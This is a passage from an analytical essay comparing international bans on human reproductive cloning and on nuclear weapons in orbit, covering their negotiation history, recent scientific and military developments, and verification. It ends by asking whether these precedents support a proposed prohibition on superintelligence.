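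To join the Council of Europe's binding protocol, a state must first join the Council's wider convention on biomedicine. Britain stayed out of that convention largely because it considered the rules on embryo research too strict, and Germany because it considered them too lax. Both countries had their own laws against reproductive cloning, so their absence from the protocol had little to do with their views on that practice.

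Most bans on human reproductive cloning are national laws. The usual estimate, from the late 2010s, is that about 70 countries have one, though any count depends on how one treats countries whose laws cover cloning only indirectly. Langlois points out that most of these laws refer to nuclear transfer, so they may not cover newer methods. A similar gap emerged in Britain in November 2001, when a court ruled that the country's embryo law did not apply to cloned embryos because the law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Parliament passed a separate ban less than three weeks later.

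The United States has no federal law that bans reproductive cloning outright. The House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did, because too many senators wanted to keep research cloning legal. Several states ban reproductive cloning. The Food and Drug Administration says that anyone trying to clone a child would need its permission, although Congress has never explicitly given it that power.

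### How the UN treaty failed

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a treaty. That December the assembly set up a committee to consider a convention against "the reproductive cloning of human beings". *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning laws, describes the drafts that followed. France and Germany proposed banning reproductive cloning and leaving research cloning for later. Spain and the United States wanted to ban both. Costa Rica then took over the campaign for a total ban, with a draft that would have required every party to make all human cloning a crime.

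In November 2003 the assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the decision for two years. Members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference had proposed the delay as a compromise. The full assembly shortened it to one year, but the two camps were no closer in 2004. By then Belgium was leading the supporters of a narrow ban. Italy suggested that the committee write a non-binding declaration to avoid a divisive vote on the rival treaties.

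The committee voted on the declaration on 18 February 2005. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records how evenly it was divided. Belgium won a vote, by 59 to 47, to add a reference to what UNESCO had said about reproductive cloning, but then lost a vote, by 52 to 55, to replace the clause on "all forms of human cloning". The committee approved the text by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions.

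The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. C-Fam, which campaigned for a total ban, reports in *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning* that at least six absent countries asked to be counted in favour. Even with them, supporters made up less than half of the UN's 191 members.

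The declaration asks states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government can read "inasmuch as" to mean "because", which calls for a ban on all cloning, or "to the extent that", which calls for a ban only on the incompatible kinds. The British delegate voted against the text because it could be taken as a call for a total ban, and said the declaration would not affect research in Britain. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the Bush administration's side claimed the declaration as a victory.

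### Medical promise or the moral status of embryos

The simplest explanation is that governments agreed about reproductive cloning, which offered almost no benefit, and disagreed about research cloning, which promised new treatments. Britain, South Korea and Japan all voted against the declaration. Britain cited the hope of helping millions of patients, and South Korea said that research cloning could save countless people from suffering. Japan had decided in July 2004 to let its scientists make cloned embryos, and its delegate told the committee that the declaration would not change that.

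South Korea's hopes for research cloning were based partly on a fraud. In February 2004 the Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk announced that he had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, which made him a national hero. Investigators found in the winter of 2005–06 that he had fabricated his results. Scientists did not obtain such cells until 2013. By then they could reprogram ordinary adult cells into stem cells without eggs or embryos, and research cloning has yet to produce an established treatment. The governments that rejected a total ban were protecting research that has so far been worth far less than they expected.

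However, the medical benefits explain only one side's behaviour. Supporters of a total ban also opposed reproductive cloning, so they could have accepted the Franco-German treaty without giving up anything practical and continued to argue about research. According to Langlois, some of them refused because they thought that banning one kind of cloning would imply approval of the other. They preferred no treaty to a narrow one, while governments with research programmes wanted a narrow ban and preferred no treaty to a total one. Each possible treaty therefore faced a large group of states that would rather have had none, even though everyone opposed reproductive cloning.

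The seabed negotiators had broken a similar deadlock by limiting their treaty to nuclear weapons and leaving out American listening devices. That worked because the Soviet Union had no moral objection to the devices. Supporters of a total cloning ban, by contrast, believed that taking an embryo apart for its cells killed a human being. The American delegate told the committee that nobody should create a human life in order to destroy it for someone else's benefit. C-Fam reports that Uganda welcomed the declaration for protecting "the sanctity of human life". Anyone who holds this view will find it hard to accept a treaty that leaves out research cloning, even if the omission makes little practical difference.

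On this rival reading, the talks failed because countries disagreed about the moral status of embryos, and cloning only prompted the dispute. The positions of some rich countries support this reading. The United States led the campaign against research cloning, even though it had one of the world's largest medical research industries and stood to gain a great deal from new treatments.

Neither reading fits every vote. Norway and Canada banned both kinds of cloning at home and still voted against the declaration. Norway saw no merit in a non-binding text, and Canada thought the vote would deepen the divisions. Russia voted in favour but hoped that states would allow research cloning. Germany, which had helped to propose the narrow treaty, also voted in favour but complained that fewer than half the members supported the text.

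The two readings are also compatible. If research cloning had offered no prospect of medical benefit, governments would have had little reason to protect it, and a total ban might have passed. Its opponents would have had much less reason to reject a treaty limited to reproductive cloning if the research had not destroyed embryos.

The talks deadlocked even though they began early. In 2001, nobody had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and no company was selling a treatment made from such cells. But as with the Moon Agreement, the prospect of benefits was enough for some to defend this use of cloning.

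### The second attempt, at UNESCO

UNESCO reopened the question in 2008. That year, a working group from its committee of independent bioethics experts recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning. The group withdrew the idea as premature in 2009, then called again for a convention or a moratorium in 2010. The committee did not adopt the group's 2011 draft statement, even though the draft left research cloning to national law, which should have removed the main obstacle.

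Governments were even less enthusiastic. At the 2010 meeting, the American delegation could not see why a convention was under discussion again, and Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. One expert asked why the two countries considered a treaty premature when they had thought one timely in 2001.

The outgoing chair of the experts' committee said in 2011 that states would never reach consensus, because the underlying dispute was about the status of the early embryo. This supports the rival reading. Reprogrammed adult cells had by then made research cloning less important to medicine, which should have made a compromise easier if its payoff had been the main obstacle. But governments had also grown reluctant to negotiate new treaties of any kind, and the committees' insistence on consensus gave each member a veto. Some experts also doubted that the fear of burdening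 a clone with someone else's life was a strong enough reason for a ban.

In 2015 the experts again recommended a binding ban, and this time the governments' committee called their advice "pertinent and timely". Langlois suggests that the first stem cells from cloned human embryos, produced in 2013, may have made a cloned child seem a real possibility. The United States had also lost its place on the committee. UNESCO still did not begin drafting a treaty, so even a ban that would require governments to give up almost nothing can fail if they see no urgent need for it.

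### Has anyone tried?

Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. Clonaid never allowed the genetic tests that could have proved its claim. The fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos said in 2009 that he had transferred cloned embryos to the wombs of four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy. Other scientists have never confirmed his claim, so even an attempt to clone a person remains unverified.

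It is hard to credit the bans with the absence of cloned children, because the difficulty of the procedure may have done as much as the law to prevent them. Laws and professional disgrace do not stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. He could use ordinary fertility treatment and a well-tested editing tool, while anyone trying to clone a child would need far more eggs and surrogate mothers and would have to expect many failures.

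Cloning has become somewhat easier since Dolly. In January 2018 scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai announced the birth of two long-tailed macaques, the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly. They had treated the embryos with chemicals that help reset the genes. In January 2024 a team including some of the same scientists described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than three years. Faulty placentas had killed many earlier clones, so the team moved the inner cells of the cloned embryo into the outer shell of an ordinary embryo, and that shell formed a normal placenta.

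| Animal | Reconstructed eggs | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Surviving births | Births per reconstructed egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, born 1996 | 277 | 29 | 13 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Long-tailed macaques, announced 2018 | 109 | 79 | 21 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Rhesus monkey, described 2024 | 113 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0.9% |

Each surviving macaque required about ten surrogate mothers. Both monkey experiments relied on cells from fetuses. Futurism's *Meat Space* contrasts this with Dolly, whose genes came from an adult. When the Shanghai scientists used cells from adult macaques, they transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates, and the two infants born died within about a day. The failure with adult cells matters because the people most likely to want a clone, including parents hoping to have a child of their own, would be adults. Given these experiments, human cloning is probably feasible,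 but it is still far from reliable.

### Eggs made from skin and blood

Some recent work uses the first steps of cloning for a different purpose. In September 2025 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs from skin cells. Mitalipov's laboratory had obtained the first stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* explains that the team put the nucleus of a skin cell into an emptied donor egg, as in cloning. They then used a chemical to make the egg discard half of its 46 chromosomes, so that sperm could supply the other half. A child born this way would have two genetic parents and would not be a clone.

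The team made 82 such eggs, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists create human eggs in the lab, using skin cells* (2025). Scimex's *Human eggs made from skin cells can be fertilised* reports that about 9 per cent of them, or roughly seven, became blastocysts after fertilisation. The scientists did not grow the blastocysts any further. None of the embryos had the right chromosomes, because the eggs had discarded about half of theirs more or less at random. One embryo had 48 chromosomes, with some duplicated and others missing. Paula Amato, a team member, thinks clinical trials are at least a decade away.

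The Californian company Conception is trying to make eggs without nuclear transfer. In June 2026 it announced, in *The first early human eggs from stem cells*, that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and grown these into miniature ovaries containing early eggs. *Securing Maternal Identity*, an article on Jewish law and fertility treatment, notes that the eggs are not yet mature enough to fertilise. By 2016, scientists had already produced healthy mouse pups from eggs made from skin cells.

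If either method succeeds, it could weaken the case for reproductive cloning, because laboratory-made eggs would let many infertile people have a genetically related child without copying anybody. But the same eggs could make cloning easier, because a laboratory that could grow mature eggs from blood would no longer need egg donors. Nuclear transfer uses up many donated eggs, and collecting them is unpleasant and carries some risk for the donor. Nigeria's delegate warned the UN committee in 2005 that cloning would expose women in developing countries to exploitation.

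The Oregon method may also fall under some bans and not others, depending on their wording. The Council of Europe protocol would probably allow it, because the resulting child would not be genetically identical to anyone. A national law that forbids nuclear transfer with human eggs might prohibit it, although its drafters were thinking of clones.

### Bodies for organs

Recent proposals to grow human bodies for their organs would give people a new reason to clone themselves. Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025), in *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, discuss using stem cells to make "bodyoids", animal or human bodies that could never be conscious or feel anything. Nobody has made one, but they might supply organs for transplants and replace living animals in experiments. Charlesworth and colleagues consider the ethical problems substantial, especially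 for human bodies.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the founders of R3 Bio, a Californian startup, had pitched something closer to cloning. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Startup Pitches 'Brainless Clones' To Serve the Role of Backup Human Bodies*, they proposed growing a baby version of a customer, with just enough brain to stay alive, in case the customer needed a kidney or liver. A more distant plan was to move the customer's brain into a younger cloned body. Silicon Canals reports that the magazine cited a 2023 letter to stakeholders, signed by the founder John Schloendorn, that discussed "body replacement cloning".

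R3 Bio categorically denies the reports. It has publicly described its work as developing brainless animal "organ sacks". Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company says it works with microscopic structures in cell culture, not live primates, and remarks that the statement does not address whether the coverage was accurate. Even if the reports are correct, they describe an ambition, and there is no evidence that the company has cloned anything.

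An even weaker claim came in July 2026, when the longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson said he had cloned himself "as a newborn". Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”*, explains that Johnson only had some of his cells reprogrammed into stem cells, which laboratories have been able to do since 2007.

These proposals combine the two uses of cloning that governments tried to separate in their bans. A cloned body grown for its organs would develop far beyond a five-day embryo, but its makers would not intend it to become a child. The potential benefit is also large, because many patients die waiting for transplants, and they would be much less likely to reject an organ from their own clone. Wealthy people already willing to spend heavily on living longer would be an obvious market.

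Public revulsion may be a bigger obstacle to bodyoids than the law. In Wired's *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow ‘Organ Sacks’ to Replace Animal Testing* (2026), Hank Greely, one of the three scholars who proposed bodyoids, predicts a strong "yuck factor" but says it will depend partly on what the bodies look like and how they behave. Laws that forbid placing a cloned embryo in a womb would probably cover a body grown in a surrogate mother, but perhaps not one grown in an artificial womb, if anyone builds one. The Council of Europe protocol's coverage could differ from country to country, because each party would have to decide whether a body without a working brain is a human being.

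## Pressure on the orbital ban from 1967 to 2026

If states accepted the orbital ban only because they gave up little by doing so, it should come under pressure whenever a nuclear weapon in orbit starts to look useful. That has happened at least twice. In the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted a way round American radars, and in the 2020s Russia faced opponents whose armed forces relied on thousands of satellites.

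### A missile that stops short of one orbit

On 25 January 1967, two days before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature, the Soviet Union launched a rocket from Baikonur in Kazakhstan. Its payload flew most of the way round the world and came down on Soviet territory. The Soviet government announced the payload as an ordinary satellite, Cosmos 139, but the flight was a successful test of the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS).

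An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,200 kilometres and falls back in an arc. A FOBS missile levels out at about 150 kilometres and reaches orbital speed, so it would keep circling the Earth unless a braking rocket brought it down. It could therefore attack from any direction, including over the South Pole, while American warning radars faced north. The low path also keeps it hidden behind the curve of the Earth for longer. A ground radar can detect an object 1,200 kilometres up from about 3,600 kilometres away, but it can detect one at 150 kilometres only from about 1,400 kilometres away, which the missile covers in three minutes.

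To gain this surprise, the Soviet Union accepted a smaller warhead and worse accuracy. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, revealed the system on 3 November 1967, he said it was too inaccurate to destroy missile silos but might hit bombers on the ground. The Pentagon had studied the same idea and decided it did not need such a system.

McNamara also said the system did not violate the treaty, because it would not complete an orbit and the tests had carried no nuclear warheads. The lack of warheads was enough to make the tests legal. But the treaty does not mention completing an orbit, and a weapon that needs a rocket to stop it circling the Earth is in orbit as physicists define it. The treaty had been in force for less than four weeks, so the American government had a good reason not to find a violation. It also had little to fear from the weapon, since it was building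 new radars that could detect objects beyond the horizon.

The Soviet Union put the missiles into service in 1969, in 18 silos at Baikonur. Soon afterwards the United States began launching satellites that could detect a missile's exhaust whichever way it flew, which removed much of the missiles' advantage of surprise. The SALT II treaty of 1979 prohibited systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". It required the Soviet Union to dismantle 12 of the 18 launchers and let it convert the other six for testing. The United States never ratified SALT II, but the Soviet Union had retired the missiles by early 1983. As the sceptics would expect, the two countries closed this gap in the orbital ban only after the weapon had lost most of its value.

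The gap reopened after the 1991 START treaty, which also banned fractional orbital missiles, expired in 2009 and its successor left out the ban. China had never joined any of these agreements. On 27 July 2021, according to the Pentagon, it launched a missile on a fractional orbit with a glider that flew about 40,000 kilometres, almost the circumference of the Earth. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. A missile that can arrive from the south is attractive to a country worried about American missile defences, most of which face north. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) forecast that China could have 60 fractional orbital missiles by 2035 and Russia 12.

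### Cosmos 2553 and the veto of 2024

Russia launched the satellite Cosmos 2553 in February 2022, weeks before it invaded Ukraine, and said it was for surveillance and remote sensing. The satellite circles about 2,000 kilometres up, inside the inner Van Allen belt, where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons. Most operators avoid the region because the radiation damages electronics. Gough (2026) points out in *Detecting Atomic Weapons in Space* that the orbit makes sense for testing how long a satellite can survive radiation.

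In February 2024 the American government announced that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, but had not deployed it. President Putin denied this. American officials later linked the satellite Cosmos 2553 to the programme, and *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) describes their suspicion that it was testing components of the weapon. A satellite can test electronics without carrying a bomb, so even if the officials were right, Cosmos 2553 did not necessarily break the treaty.

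On 24 April 2024 the UN Security Council voted on a resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia complained that the text covered only weapons of mass destruction, and the next month it proposed its own resolution against all weapons in space. Seven members voted for it and seven against, so it failed.

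The veto is consistent with both a secret weapons programme and an ordinary diplomatic dispute. It looks suspicious because a government with no such weapon would have lost little by reaffirming a treaty it had already signed. But the American draft also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, and the treaty allows such development. Russia had also argued for years that a ban should cover conventional weapons, because it feared American technology in that area. The veto weakened the ban politically, because a founding member had blocked a statement of support for it.

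### Reports of a finished weapon

The DIA published a new report on threats in space on 26 October 2026. According to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026), the agency thinks Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could cause the "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites". The DIA had made a similar assessment in 2024. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026) quotes a Chinese military commentator who accused the United States of exaggerating other countries' weapons to justify its own.

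A more urgent claim followed on 23 November, when the broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, compared the German versions of the story. According to them, Russia built the satellite several years ago, has kept it near Moscow and could launch it within 60 days, and the weapon would be ready for use soon afterwards. The information came from warnings that intelligence services wrote in early November and some NATO states then shared.

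The reports are less definite than the headlines. Lewis found that they differ on whether Russia is able to launch the satellite, intends to launch it, or is apparently planning to. They also omit how confident the analysts were, which matters a great deal in an intelligence warning. One of the journalists attributed the information to security and defence experts in Western intelligence services, but did not say whether the reporters had seen the warnings.

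The name Sputnik-S had already appeared in a December 2024 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) treats the German investigation as corroborating that column, and describes Sputnik-S as a suspected operational version of Cosmos 2553. However, the column and the investigation may rely on the same intelligence, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

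Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda and said Russia strictly observes the Outer Space Treaty (Cotterell, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the claims were hardly worth taking seriously.

Some independent experts are doubtful too. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, called the evidence of anything nuclear "extremely thin and I am being generous here" (Cole, 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). He said that Sputnik-S was not new, since earlier reports had described it as the delayed second satellite of a pair. He also said that the United States had eventually accepted that Cosmos 2553 carried nothing nuclear. Podvig works from public evidence, so he could be wrong about a programme that Russia has hidden, but nobody outside the governments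 concerned can check the intelligence.

No launch was publicly known as of 5 December 2026. If the German reports are right, Russia has had a finished weapon for several years without putting it in orbit. The ban may be part of the reason, but so may technical faults, fear of angering China, or doubts about whether the weapon is worth using.

### Why satellites changed the weapon's value

The negotiators of the 1960s thought mainly about bombs that would fall from orbit onto cities, and missiles could already do that better. The weapon that Western governments now describe would explode in space and destroy satellites. There were only about two dozen satellites in 1962. Cotterell cites a European Space Agency estimate of about 15,800 working satellites today, and most are in low orbits.

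Armed forces used to depend on a few large satellites, which an enemy could attack one at a time. The United States, China, India and Russia have each destroyed a satellite with a missile fired from land, sea or air. Such missiles are nearly useless against a large constellation such as Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, counted 7,852 Starlink satellites in steady operation in March 2026. Losing even a hundred would hardly affect the service. An attacker would need thousands of missiles to destroy them all, but a single nuclear explosion could disable most of them.

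Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink to communicate since 2022, which has shown Russia how useful a satellite network can be. Russian diplomats have told a UN committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation". Russia also has far fewer satellites than the United States, so it would lose less if every country lost its satellites. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, worried about the same imbalance when he opposed anti-satellite missiles.

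### What one explosion would do

*Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate. It simulates a one-megaton explosion 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic and follows its effects on 13,306 satellites.

The first burst of X-rays does little harm. It reaches only satellites within about 2,400 kilometres that the Earth does not shield, and in the simulation it disables 2.9 per cent of them. The bomb's radioactive debris is more dangerous because it gives off electrons as it decays. The Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons, which spread into a belt around the planet. Satellites fly through the belt several times a day and absorb more radiation each time, until their electronics fail.

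At its most intense, the belt delivers about 30 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a second behind two millimetres of aluminium. Petersen and colleagues assumed in their main case that a satellite fails after 40,000 rads, which would take 22 minutes at that rate. Satellites spend only part of each orbit in the belt, and much of that time in weaker regions, so half of them survive for almost two days. After a week, 98 per cent have failed.

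| Size of explosion | If satellites fail at 40,000 rads | If satellites fail at 120,000 rads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton | 98% lost in a week | 72% lost in a week, 97% in 15 days |
| 100 kilotons | 90% lost in about a month | 90% lost in about three months |
| 10 kilotons | 92% lost in a year | 19% lost in a year |

Dead satellites cannot steer out of each other's way. The simulation produces about 19 collisions in the first year, compared with about one without the explosion. Air resistance gradually pulls the lower satellites down, but about 2,100 are still in orbit after ten years, along with thousands of new fragments. The operators could not simply launch replacements, because the electrons might remain dangerous for years, as they did after the American test of 1962.

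The effect depends heavily on where the explosion happens. Petersen and colleagues chose the South Atlantic because its unusually weak magnetic field helps to produce one of the most intense belts. The same explosion above parts of the Indian Ocean and Indonesia would create no lasting belt, because the electrons would drift into the atmosphere and disappear. They also don't know how long the debris would stay high enough to feed the belt. Even with their lowest estimate of the electron supply, the belt would disable more than 99 per cent of satellites within 30 days at the lower tolerance, so this uncertainty affects the timing more than the outcome.

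The simulation is less useful for judging who would suffer most, because it gives every satellite the same radiation tolerance, a rough average of ordinary commercial satellites and hardened military ones. In a real attack, many commercial satellites would probably fail sooner and some military ones would last much longer. The weapon would therefore do the most certain damage to companies and neutral countries. Starlink would account for more than half the losses, but the explosion would also threaten Russia's own satellites, China's growing constellations and the crews of two space stations. Its electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and electronics in parts of South America.

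This damage to bystanders limits the weapon's value, because using it would harm almost every country with satellites, including the attacker's friends. It might still be useful as a threat. A state losing a war could warn that it would destroy everyone's satellites if its enemies did not stop. The threat would be more believable from a country that depended on satellites less than its enemies did.

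### What orbit adds to a missile

A state can destroy satellites with a nuclear weapon without breaking the orbital ban if it keeps the weapon on a missile and launches it when war comes, as the United States prepared to do in the 1960s. The place Petersen and colleagues chose over the South Atlantic is about 11,000 kilometres from western Russia, within range of Russian intercontinental missiles. The explosion would violate the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in space, but that would probably not deter a government willing to start a nuclear attack.

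The orbital ban therefore denies Russia only the extra benefit of keeping the bomb in orbit, which may be small. Podvig told Cole that even for a state that wanted to attack satellites this way, putting the bomb in orbit was "not the best way to do it". Like the orbital bombs of the 1960s, it would be impossible to repair and might be in the wrong place when the order came.

But an orbital weapon has some advantages. Huber suggests that it could appeal to a state facing effective missile defences, which might shoot down a missile on its way up. The United States is building a much larger missile defence system, Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. A bomb already in orbit would also give almost no warning, and using it would not require a missile launch that the United States might take for an attack on its cities. Because everyone would know the bomb was there, Russia could use it to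 frighten other countries without firing it, as American officials feared the Soviet Union would do in 1962.

Destroying satellites has become far more valuable since 1967, but the treaty has never barred states from preparing to do it from the ground. If Russia keeps its weapon out of orbit, the reason may be that attacking from the ground is nearly as good. The current case is therefore a weaker test of the ban than it first appears.

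### Detecting a warhead in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty has no procedure for checking whether a satellite is carrying a nuclear weapon. As Porteous explains, Article X lets states ask to watch one another's launches, but the host can refuse. The old American worry that inspectors would expose spy satellites has weakened because a smaller share of launches now carries them. The share was 40 per cent of launch attempts in the year before the treaty opened for signature, and Huber puts it at 5 per cent today.

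Danagoulian, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes using the natural radiation around Cosmos 2553 to check whether it carries a thermonuclear bomb. When fast protons in the Van Allen belt hit a heavy metal such as uranium, they knock out neutrons. A thermonuclear bomb probably contains more than 100 kilograms of uranium and similar metals, so it would give off far more neutrons than an ordinary satellite made mostly of aluminium. An inspecting satellite could look for these neutrons from four kilometres away with a detector 30 centimetres square. It would also record the direction the neutrons came from, because some rise out of the atmosphere.

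The signal is so faint that the detector would register only about five neutrons from the bomb in a week, enough for a 99 per cent chance of detecting at least one. Ten detectors one kilometre away could detect the bomb in about an hour. Russian and American satellites have already passed within about four to ten kilometres of other countries' satellites without causing a crisis, so the longer distance may be politically acceptable.

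A state could hide the bomb by wrapping it in plastic, which slows neutrons. According to Danagoulian, with 20 centimetres of polyethylene the inspector would need a detector about 1.6 metres square, although the plastic would also trap heat and might damage the weapon over time. Lead and tungsten can produce a similar signal, so a positive result would need further checks. The method also depends on protons that are dense at an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres but far sparser at 500 kilometres, where most satellites are.

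Huber instead proposes an inspecting satellite that carries its own source of radiation. It would fire a beam of high-energy photons, similar to powerful X-rays, at the suspect satellite. The beam would split some of the uranium or plutonium atoms in any bomb on board, and a detector would pick up the neutrons they released. The method would work in low orbits, at distances of 0.7 to 2.9 kilometres depending on the equipment, and would give the suspect satellite less than 1 per cent of the radiation it normally receives in five years.

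Huber designed the method for a harder problem, a warhead disguised as one satellite in a huge constellation. Checking all 7,852 Starlink satellites would take 69 inspecting satellites five years, with a 90 per cent chance of finding a single bomb. Checking a random tenth would need only 17, or two of more advanced designs. The chance of catching a cheat would then be roughly:

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)^number of warheads

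This gives about 37 per cent for five warheads, which might be enough to deter a state from deploying them, but only 9 per cent for one. One bomb is enough to wreck low orbit, so a method that works best against large numbers is poorly suited to the weapon Russia may have.

Nobody has yet built a laser suitable for Huber's beam that can operate in space. The method also needs the other side's cooperation, because a satellite can easily move away from an inspecting spacecraft that has to stay close. Danagoulian's detector is passive, so a state might try it without permission, but the suspect satellite could still move away.

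An inspection in orbit would also come late. Sputnik-S would reportedly be ready for use soon after launch, so by the time a week of measurements had confirmed that it carried a bomb, Russia could already threaten to detonate the bomb. Inspecting satellites before launch would avoid this problem, but Russia would have to let inspectors in.

Three organisations that work on space and nuclear security, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Secure World Foundation, have been discussing these choices with officials and experts. According to the Secure World Foundation, they concluded after a meeting in Geneva in May 2026 that states should strengthen the ban, but probably not by renegotiating the treaty. Reopening the text would give any party a chance to weaken it. Their second report came out on 23 November, the same day as the German stories. According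 to Cotterell, the report calls verification "feasible" but difficult, and suggests joint tests of detectors, rules for handling disputed evidence and voluntary inspections before launch.

These are sensible first steps, but a voluntary inspection is most useful for a state with nothing to hide. If Russia invited inspectors to look at Sputnik-S and they found no warhead, the result could discredit the German reports. If Russia refused an inspection, other governments would become more suspicious but still have no proof. The United States, Russia and China recently agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, where they could discuss voluntary inspections.

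### Holding, bending and failing

Whether the ban has survived depends partly on what it would mean for it to fail.

| Outcome | What states would do | Record up to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The ban holds | Keep nuclear weapons out of orbit even when they see some use for them there | No nuclear weapon known to have been in orbit |
| The ban bends | Stay within the text but avoid its purpose, or stop supporting it in public | Soviet fractional orbital missiles; the Russian veto; Sputnik-S in storage, if it exists |
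| The ban fails | Put a nuclear weapon in orbit, or leave the treaty to do so, while others accept it or follow | No known case |

By these standards the ban has bent several times but is not known to have failed. It has also gained parties, reaching 118 by August 2026, according to the Secure World Foundation (2026). But most of the new parties could not have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, so their support matters less than Russia's.

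A single violation would not necessarily end the ban. If Russia put a nuclear weapon in orbit and other governments, including China, made it remove the weapon, the ban might become stronger. The ban would fail if the United States or China responded with their own orbital weapons, or if governments came to treat the Russian one as normal. China's reaction would matter most, because Russia depends on Chinese trade and China has a large and growing number of satellites to lose.

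Russia could also leave the treaty legally by giving a year's notice. It has not given notice, so a launch in the next few weeks would plainly break the treaty. A state that withdrew first would at least be admitting that the rule had applied to it. Either breaking the treaty or withdrawing from it would fit the sceptics' explanation.

The hardest case to judge would be a launch that Russia described as routine. Western governments might announce that the satellite carried a bomb, Russia would deny it, and other countries would have to decide whom to believe. Those that wanted to avoid a confrontation could say that nobody had proved a violation. The ban might then remain formally in force for years while a nuclear weapon was in orbit.

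The 60-day period in the German reports ends in early January 2027. If Russia has launched nothing by then, that will not show that the ban restrained it, because the warnings described what Russia could do and Sputnik-S may not exist. Stronger evidence would show that Russia had a working weapon and that its leaders decided against launching it because of the treaty or the likely reaction abroad. Historians got that kind of evidence about the American decisions of 1962 and 1963 only when the government opened its files decades later.

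## Whether the precedents carry over to advanced AI

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The text, which the forum user plex (2025) reposted in *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supported going ahead. Three days later Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) reported more than 30,000 signatures, including those of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

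The statement cites no earlier ban, but some people who want to halt the most dangerous AI do. Their examples of things governments have already put off limits include weapons in space, Antarctic mining and the engineering of human beings. They are answering the common charge that trying to halt a technology is futile. Mindplex, for example, calls the statement an "ultimately futile attempt to halt the march of technological progress".

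The bans are good evidence against the general claim that governments always go ahead with whatever engineers might make possible. Governments had finished an agreement for licensing Antarctic mines and chose a ban instead. But because of the selection effect, the surviving treaties can't show that states would give up something they badly wanted.

At least one proposal for an AI treaty relies on other precedents. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, draws on American and Soviet nuclear agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol. All of these dealt with things that some states or companies already had. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also compensated countries for giving up nuclear weapons by letting them use nuclear power. That makes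 it a closer model for anyone who thinks a ban on superintelligence would mean giving up something valuable.

### What AI already pays

Critics of the comparison reply that AI is already valuable, whereas nobody had earned money or won a battle with a bomb in orbit. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models have gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He runs Anthropic, a leading American developer, so he has inside knowledge but is also describing his own company's product.

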